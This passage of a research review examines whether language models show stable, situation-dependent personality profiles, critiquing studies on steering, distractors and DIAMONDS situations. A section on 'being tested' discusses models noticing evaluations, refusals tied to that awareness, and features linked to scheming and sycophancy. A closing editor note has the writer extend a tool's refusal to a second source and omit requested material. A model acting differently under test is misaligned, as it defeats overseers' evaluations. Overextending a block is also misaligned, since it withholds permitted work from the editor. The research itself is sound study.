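The researchers report profiles for nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. (Their description of the setup lists ten, two of which are versions of the same Llama model with further training on medical data.) A model's profile in a register consists of 20 percentages, one for each behaviour. They split the scenarios randomly into halves and correlated the profiles from each half, then correlated the full profiles from different registers.

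| Profiles compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the scenarios in one register | .933 |
| Two different registers | .76 (range .37 to .97) |
| The two advice registers | .89 |
| Choosing for itself and carrying out a task | .63 |

If a model's profile were identical in every register, noise alone would lower the correlation only to about .96, so the drop to .76 reflects a real change in behaviour.

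The same models answered the questionnaires that the 20 behaviours came from. Their questionnaire scores differed from their choices in the scenarios by an average of 22.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a fifth of the gaps were at least 40 points. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. The models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. Agreement indicates impulsiveness for 11 of the 12 items on that questionnaire, so part of the gap may be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found.

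### What the correlation of .933 includes

Each of these profiles covers 20 behaviours in one register, so they are not if-then profiles like those of the camp researchers, who followed one behaviour across several situations. These profiles could stay the same each time they were measured without showing in which situations a given behaviour occurs.

Liu and colleagues also did not subtract the average model's score for each behaviour before computing the correlations, so a pattern common to all the models counts towards every model's stability. Suppose the variance across behaviours in half a profile is 1, and consists of a part S that all models share, a part U specific to the model and noise E. The correlation between halves is S + U, but the stability of the model-specific part is U / (U + E). With the published correlation of .933, E is .067, and the stability of the model-specific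 part could be .87 (if S is .50) or only .33 (if S is .90).

The design makes a large shared part likely. Option A was always the riskier or looser choice and option B the more cautious or controlled one. Choosing B raised the score for seven behaviours, such as organisation and fairness, and lowered it for the other 13, such as financial risk. The seven models with a reported figure chose A about 21 per cent of the time on average.

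A model that ignored the scenarios and picked B 79 per cent of the time would score about 79 on seven behaviours and 21 on the rest. The variance between behaviours would be .35 × .65 × .58², or .077, and the noise in a score based on 20 scenarios would be .79 × .21 / 20, or .008. Its two half-profiles would therefore correlate at about .077/.085, or .90, even though its answers did not depend on the scenarios' content.

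The real models evidently responded to the content, since their explanations usually fit the option they chose. But a general preference for caution and a preference for the letter B would look the same in these profiles. Swapping the options in half of the scenarios would distinguish the two.

### What a standardized analysis would require

To turn these data into if-then profiles, we would compare each behaviour across the registers. Liu and colleagues report that a model's highest and lowest scores for a behaviour across the four registers were 23.4 points apart on average. Some of this gap is noise, because with 40 scenarios per register, a model whose true rate was 21 per cent in all four would still show a range of about 13 points. The rest could be a change that all the models share, such as being more organised when carrying out a task.

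The following invented figures show how much difference standardizing can make. They give the percentage of scenarios in which a model gives in to pressure.

| | Chooses for itself | Everyday advice | Task advice | Carries out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models (standard deviation) | 20 (5) | 40 (5) | 50 (5) | 70 (5) |
| One model, first half | 25 | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| The same model, second half | 20 | 45 | 50 | 65 |

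The two raw profiles correlate at .95. But the standard scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0 in the first half and 0, 1, 0 and −1 in the second, which correlate at zero. This model gives in much as the others do, and its small departures from them in the first half don't recur in the second.

Liu and colleagues have the data for such an analysis, which they could repeat for each of the 20 behaviours. It would be a useful start, but a convincing study would need more:

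- More kinds of situation. Two unrelated four-point profiles correlate above .5 a quarter of the time.
- More models that don't share a family. If a third of the models are versions of Llama, the group average partly describes Llama.
- Options in both orders. Standardizing removes only the average preference for B, so a model with an unusually strong preference could still have a stable profile across the 20 behaviours.
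- Real differences between models. Standard scores for cheating mean very little if all the models refuse to cheat.
- A comparison with mismatched pairs, in which one model's first profile is correlated with another model's second. These correlations should average slightly below zero.
- Several sets of instructions, to find out whether a profile belongs to the network or to one particular prompt.

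Meyer and colleagues propose that a profile driven by traits should reproduce itself across items, framings and tasks. This is too strict for an if-then profile if it means that the behaviour must stay the same when the framing changes. The way the behaviour changes should reproduce itself instead.

### Activity that clusters by topic

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for situation-dependent personality in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They sorted questions into 30 topics, such as relationships, education and fashion. For each topic, they told the model to answer once with a given trait and once with its opposite. They then picked out the neurons, the network's basic units, whose rate of activation differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two sets of answers.

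The selected neurons varied with the topic. On a map of the activity, topics within one trait were sometimes as far apart as two different traits. In a further analysis of four topics with 1,200 questions each, questions on the same topic formed distinct clusters. Wei and colleagues see this as evidence of the stable situation-behaviour patterns that Mischel and Shoda described.

The clusters show that the network's activity contains information about the topic, as we would expect of any network that can answer questions about both music and parenting. They don't show that the network behaves differently on the two topics. The researchers also produced the clusters with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the directions that best separate the topics. When each data point has thousands of dimensions, this method can find some separation even between arbitrary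 groups, so it needs to be tested on questions that weren't used to fit it.

The researchers set all unselected neurons to zero, which may also have contributed to the clustering. If they did this separately for each topic, as their description suggests, two questions on the same topic would have zeros in the same places and look alike for that reason alone. Repeating the analysis with neurons unrelated to personality would be a good check. If their activity also clusters by topic, the clusters are not evidence about personality.

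Wei and colleagues do report some effects on behaviour in models they had steered, meaning that they changed the models' internal activity to push answers towards a trait. For example, answers about history and nostalgia scored 1.64 standard deviations below average for neuroticism. But this is one of the extremes among 30 topics, and their benchmark has only three questions per topic for each trait. If they scored each question once for the trait and once for its opposite, chance alone would put the highest and lowest topics roughly 0.8 standard deviations from the average. Most of the extremes they list are fairly close to that, though the history and nostalgia score is about twice as far from the average.

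### Features found within matched situations

Holding the situation constant is the best way to keep the topic out of the comparison. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this with one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They took their situations from a dataset that extends the Riverside Situational Q-sort. For each trait they used 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one gave a reaction high in the trait and the other a reaction low in it.

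They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for features that distinguished the two reactions. The feature they selected for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they substantially reworded the sentences, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was more sensitive to wording, and its counts went from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101.

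Zhang and colleagues strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option high in the trait.

| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
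| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

Openness hardly moved, but for the other traits, features taken from one set of situations changed the model's choices in another, which is fairly good evidence that these features have a general effect. However, the percentages are totals over all the situations, so they don't show the shape of a profile.

### What steering shows about unsteered models

Steering shows that a change in the network's activity can produce a behaviour, but not that differences in the same activity produce the model's ordinary behaviour. Similarly, if a few drinks make a quiet man talkative, this shows that alcohol can make him talk, but not how talkative he is when sober or why he is quieter than his brother. In CAPS terms, steering changes the system's state but not its structure.

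Liu and colleagues also steered their models. For each of the 20 behaviours, they extracted a direction in the network's activity and pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activity both ways along it. When the direction matched the behaviour being tested, the rate of choosing option A differed by 77.9 points between the two pushes. Control directions that came from other behaviours and were almost unrelated to the matching one still produced a difference of 42.8 points, compared with 9.1 for random directions of the same strength. Since a direction taken from one behaviour can change another this much, a change in a model's choices after steering is weak evidence about what normally controls them.

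Different directions sometimes led the model to make the same choice but explain it differently. In a scenario about scattered recipes, the direction for disorganisation led it to leave them scattered, explaining that collecting them seemed like too much structure. The direction for sensation seeking led to the same choice, but the model described looking for a recipe as a treasure hunt.

The unsteered column in the table above is better evidence of an ordinary tendency, since it shows the model choosing the conscientious option 87 per cent of the time. To find out whether the conscientiousness feature is involved in this tendency, Zhang and colleagues could record the feature's activity in each situation without steering and test whether it predicts where the model chooses the careless option. They could then suppress the feature and see whether the differences between situations shrink.

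### Repeated measurements in larger models

Most of these studies used small or old models, but some work has used larger ones. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked six proprietary models to plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. The instructions were basic, emphasised quality, or emphasised creativity. Each model planned 160 stories under each type of instruction, with the list in a new order every time.

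The researchers measured how consistent a model was by dividing the number of elements that two of its plans shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, if 32 elements appear in either plan and 8 of them appear in both, the score is .25. Choosing elements at random would give a score of about .05.

| Model | Basic | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .31 | .32 | .25 |
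| o4-mini | .22 | .24 | .20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .20 | .19 | .26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | .19 | .22 | .22 |
| GPT-4.1 | .13 | .15 | .25 |
| Qwen-Max | .08 | .09 | .09 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the models usually differed more from one another than each model did from one instruction to another. The models' average levels account for about 83 per cent of the variance in these 18 figures, the instructions for 2 per cent, and the interaction between model and instructions for 15 per cent. For example, when asked for creativity, GPT-5 varied its choices more than it did under the basic instructions, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 varied theirs less. Each figure is based on 160 plans, so noise is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

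In these studies, this is the clearest sign of if-then profiles that differ between networks, though it concerns only story planning and has three points per model. Each kind of instruction also had a single wording, so asking for creativity in another way might give different results. A consistency score also doesn't measure what the model chose. In a further test, GPT-5 was about equally consistent as an optimistic and a pessimistic writer, but it favoured very different elements.

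*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares how 11 models behave after describing themselves in the same conversation and after doing so in a separate one. Risk taking, stereotyping and two kinds of honesty stayed at broadly similar levels. But in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) almost reversed, with a correlation of about −.9 between the two settings. The study attributes this to the self-description, because a model that had just described itself as independent then resisted the user's opinions, and the effect disappeared when the self-description was in another conversation. If the reversal recurs with new questions, an earlier self-description in the same conversation is an active feature for these three models, and giving them a questionnaire before a behavioural task in one conversation changes the behaviour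 the task is meant to measure.

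## Which features of a situation matter to a language model

The camp researchers found their features by interviewing people who lived with the children all day. Nobody lives with a language model like that, so one alternative is to borrow a list of features from research on people. There is some reason to expect the list to apply to models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people responding to threats, duties and flirtation. But a model can learn how people respond to a feature without responding that way itself. It may also respond to features the lists omit because they hardly matter to people, such as whether an option is labelled A or B.

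### DIAMONDS in a model's own conversations

Before applying the eight DIAMONDS dimensions to a model, we have to decide what each would mean in the model's own conversations, rather than in situations it reads about.

| Dimension | Possible counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Duty | A task from a user or developer |
| Intellect | A difficult problem |
| Adversity | A user who criticises, blames or threatens the model |
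| Mating | None outside role-play |
| pOsitivity | Jokes, praise, a friendly tone |
| Negativity | An upset user, repeated failure at a task |
| Deception | A user's false claims, a disguised request |
| Sociality | Small talk, as opposed to hours of work with no user present |

Duty is the easiest feature to apply to a language model, but an assistant nearly always has a task, so Duty can explain little of the variation in its behaviour. Researchers would have to vary something narrower, such as how urgent the task is or who assigned it.

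Mating, as a feature of situations, has no evident counterpart for a language model unless a prompt makes the model somebody's partner, as companion apps do. The model's replies may then depend a great deal on whether the user is flirting, but the resulting if-then profile might belong to the character rather than the network.

pOsitivity and Negativity are awkward for a different reason. For people, these dimensions concern the feelings that a situation could produce. For a model, we can record the tone of the text and test whether it changes the output, which implies nothing about experience. Without feelings to refer to, it also becomes harder to separate Negativity from Adversity, since an angry message from a user would count as both.

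### Scenarios rated on DIAMONDS

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the taxonomy to design *HEART-Bench*, a test of whether language models can predict what a particular character would do. They created 11 fictional characters, most of them very high or very low on one Big Five trait, and had a language model write 1,000 memories for each. Experts drafted 64 situations with the eight dimensions in mind, and another language model expanded the drafts. In one situation, a child is backstage at a school competition. A teammate has left their model of the solar system on a bus and begs the child to blame the cleaners.

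Two psychologists rated every scenario from 1 to 7 on each dimension. Negativity scored 5 or more in 62 of the 64 scenarios, Mating scored 1 in 48, and pOsitivity never reached 7. These uneven ratings suit a test built around hard decisions, but the scenarios contain almost no information about how a model behaves when Negativity is low.

Each of the 673 questions offers four responses to a scenario. One is the response that experts judged right for the character, and the other three are other characters' responses to the same scenario. Given only the character's occupation and an identifier, the 16 models scored between 24.5 and 29.1 per cent (guessing would give 25 per cent). With relevant memories, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.9 per cent. On 150 of these questions, with the same memories, four psychology students averaged 80.8 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.0 per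 cent.

On 176 questions, the models averaged 42.6 per cent with the character's memories that best matched the scenario, 36.7 per cent with random memories of the same character, and 23.5 per cent with another character's memories for the same scenario. Using the right character's memories made the most difference, but choosing memories of similar situations also helped. This bears on if-then profiles because matched memories should have helped less if the characters had differed only in elevation.

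None of this shows which features are active for the models themselves. The DIAMONDS ratings record how two psychologists saw the scenarios, and the models were asked to choose somebody else's response. If accuracy were higher in scenarios that scored high on Duty, this would show that models predict characters better in those scenarios, but it wouldn't show how a model behaves when it has a duty itself.

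A model's ratings of situations don't show which features affect its own behaviour. Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026), in *Who We Are, Where We Are*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate the situations in people's social media posts on the eight dimensions. Its ratings predicted annotators' scores of the writers' well-being with a correlation of .53, so the model evidently picked up something real about the posts. But a model that recognises Adversity in a post may behave no differently when a user blames it for a mistake.

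To find out whether the dimensions matter to a model, we would have it respond as itself to many situations and test whether the ratings predict its responses to new ones. The ratings would have to vary more evenly than they do in HEART-Bench, and they should come from someone other than the model being tested.

### Police scenarios

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with situational judgement tests, which employers use to see how applicants would handle realistic work problems. Experts wrote 20 scenarios from police work, each with six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a model of personality that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. The researchers then generated variants that differed in urgency, threat, ambiguity, authority relations and several other attributes. The models answered as fictional police officers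 with different backgrounds and styles, giving about four million responses. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma-3-4b.

The scenario accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variance in responses and the officers' average tendencies for 3.8 per cent, leaving 57.3 per cent unexplained by either. Yet the officers' trait scores were very stable when the researchers repeated the test, with reliabilities above .86. Both results can hold because, as Epstein explained, even a small difference between averages becomes reliable over enough scenarios.

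Any if-then profiles would be in the remaining 57.3 per cent. Ties were rare (5.3 per cent), so Yost and colleagues argue that this remainder isn't random noise. A more direct check would be to calculate the officers' profile stability from one run to another, which is possible with the data from the five runs.

The 38.9 per cent also doesn't identify an active feature. The model may have responded to urgency or threat, or one of the six responses may simply have been better written in some scenarios than in others. Comparing two variants of a scenario that differ only in urgency and offer identical responses would show whether urgency itself has an effect. It would also help to check that the variants differ as intended. When human experts and GPT labelled 30 scenarios, they agreed fairly well on the level of threat but much less on ambiguity (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,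 was .73 for threat and .33 for ambiguity).

### A bad smell before a moral choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested a single feature with something like the dime experiment. They put a short, unrelated story before a moral choice. In a pleasant story, you have a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. The prompt then continues with the word "Later", a description of the choice and a question about which option you would take.

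The researchers paired every choice with the same ten stories of each kind. They removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty. The choices included 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They calculated the probability that a model would choose the option that follows a common moral rule, relative to the option that breaks it, and averaged the result over both orders of the options.

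| Model, clear cases | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Llama's drop of about 30 percentage points is the largest, but two thirds of it also occurred with neutral stories, so unpleasantness accounts for only about 9 points. Qwen's drop of nearly 13 points from neutral to unpleasant stories is better evidence that valence matters, because neutral stories didn't lower its score at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, hardly changed. In 680 harder dilemmas, where either option breaks some rule, every model's scores with neutral and unpleasant stories differed by 1 to 6 points.

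Unpleasant stories also made some models judge other people more harshly. When asked whether various everyday actions were wrong, Qwen gave "It's wrong" a probability of 12 per cent without a story, 17 per cent after a neutral one and 33 per cent after an unpleasant one. Images had similar but weaker effects on choices. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect. Letting them reason before answering reduced it but did not remove it.

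### Two readings of the distractor results, and a third

Shaw and colleagues think their findings challenge the assumption that models have stable values. On this reading, a model has no settled moral disposition, and its choices depend on whatever happens to be in the prompt. But the results also fit a lasting disposition to respond to something people consider irrelevant. Miller's mixed traits are dispositions of this kind. For example, a man may help others only when he is in a good mood, and do so all his life.

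Repeated measurement could help decide between these readings. The researchers could split the clear cases into two halves and calculate how much each of the 30 written stories lowers a model's score in each half. The two sets of 30 effects should correlate if the model has a lasting sensitivity to unpleasantness, but not if it has no settled disposition. If the sensitivity is lasting, new unpleasant stories should also lower the score by a predictable amount. To call the pattern distinctive of one model, we would also have to subtract each story's average effect across models.

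Each published average covers thousands of pairings of stories and cases, so Qwen's sensitivity isn't an accident of a few choices. The averages don't show whether all ten unpleasant stories contribute or whether the one about the drunk man at the station produces most of the effect. If that story does, "unpleasant" is too broad a description of the feature.

A third possibility, suggested by Llama's results, is that a long story makes a small model lose track of the question. Because the scores average over both orders of the options, a model that always picked option A would score 50 per cent. Llama would score 75.7 per cent if it chose by position alone in about 44 per cent of cases and answered as usual in the rest, and 66.5 per cent if it chose by position in about 64 per cent. This would be a failure to follow the prompt and would have no bearing on Llama's morals. Reporting the two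 orders separately would test this explanation.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests another explanation. In one case, it raised the possibility that the user was in a bad mood after dealing with an untidy roommate, and treated the question as one about what such a person would probably do. The prompt encourages this reading because its story is about "you", and mood is relevant to predicting a person's behaviour. We could test this explanation by making the story about someone unconnected with the choice. If Qwen's score then recovers, the active feature is the mood of the person whose choice it is predicting, rather than unpleasant text in general.

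### Being tested

Hartshorne and May designed their honesty tests so that the children had reason to think nobody would notice dishonesty, presumably because a child who suspects a trap may behave better. Whether a language model treats a prompt as a test may also be an active feature. If so, test results may not predict how the model behaves with real users.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these sometimes include a remark that the prompt looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models that made such remarks refused harmful requests more often. This is only an association. A prompt that looks like a test may also look more obviously harmful, which would lead to more refusals whether or not the model thought it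 was being tested.

The belief a model states may also differ from the one that guides its behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested. It cautions that this selection is "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Experiments that change what a model appears to believe avoid some of these problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker to nearly zero. Telling it that it was deployed (in real use) had a much weaker effect, although a researcher might treat this as equivalent to saying it was not being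 evaluated. The study suggests this is because a model can be in use and under evaluation at once. However, the marker shows only how one specially prepared model classifies prompts. An ordinary model could classify them the same way without acting any differently.

Feng and colleagues changed the activity inside the network instead. They found neurons that behaved differently when a model was generating statements that it was being tested, and suppressed the difference. Before the change, such statements appeared in 13 to 52 per cent of responses, depending on the model and test. Afterwards, they appeared in at most 1.4 per cent. Suppressing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, which might seem to show that the model's belief that it was being tested had been causing them.

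But refusals fell even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of statements about a test accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the decrease. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, since refusals partly recovered when the researchers preserved that contribution while still suppressing the statements. If these shares don't overlap, a little over 40 per cent remains. Some of that could reflect unstated recognition of the test, but it could also reflect other things the same neurons do.

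The same study followed one family of models, OLMo 3, through its training. Remarks about being tested were roughly as common after the second stage as after the first, but much more common after the last, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. A feature that is inactive in one version of a model may therefore be active in the next, so a list of active features would need checking after each round of training.

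### Three ways to find active features

The most direct method is to change one feature at a time and compare the responses, as the distractor study did. This method measures behaviour and works on any model that accepts a prompt. But it is hard to change only one thing in a text. Adding an unpleasant story also makes the prompt longer, so the neutral stories were essential for interpreting Llama's drop. Researchers can also only vary the features they think of, and they can miss interactions between them. Eight features that are either present or absent have 256 combinations, and changing each feature once from a single starting point covers nine of them. A model might respond to a user's anger only when it has no other instructions to follow, and a researcher who always included such instructions would conclude that anger doesn't matter.

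Asking the model to describe situations could suggest features that researchers haven't thought of. Following Kelly, we could show it three prompts and ask which two are alike and how they differ from the third. We could then check, as in Krahé's studies, whether the model behaves more similarly in the two it grouped together. But its answers may reflect what it has learned about how people see situations. The informants at the camp had also watched the children for weeks, whereas a model in a new conversation has usually seen none of its own past behaviour. Giving the model, or a human reader, a few hundred of the model's earlier responses to sort would more closely match what the camp researchers did.

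Examining internal activity doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, and it may reveal distinctions that nobody has named. But information can be present in a network without affecting the behaviour we care about, as with the clusters by topic that Wei and colleagues found. Changing the activity helps show whether it affects behaviour, though the change may affect several things at once. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features related to sycophancy raised awareness of being evaluated about as much as strengthening features related to scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). An experimenter who had strengthened only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming and test awareness have a special connection. Examining or changing internal activity also requires access to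 the network's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for proprietary models.

Descriptions and internal activity are therefore most useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing prompts. For example, Qwen's reasoning about the untidy roommate suggests that it responds to the mood of the person making the choice. To test this, we could write new stories that vary that person's mood but keep the events the same, predict how much Qwen's choices will change, and compare the prediction with the results.

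---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out Anthropic's June 2025 comparison of behaviour when a model called a scenario real or a test, although the brief asks for it. The researcher's tool returned a refusal for that study, with an instruction not to look for it under another address. The Anthropic post reports the same study, so I judged that the refusal covers it too. If you can clear the source, the comparison belongs under "Being tested".
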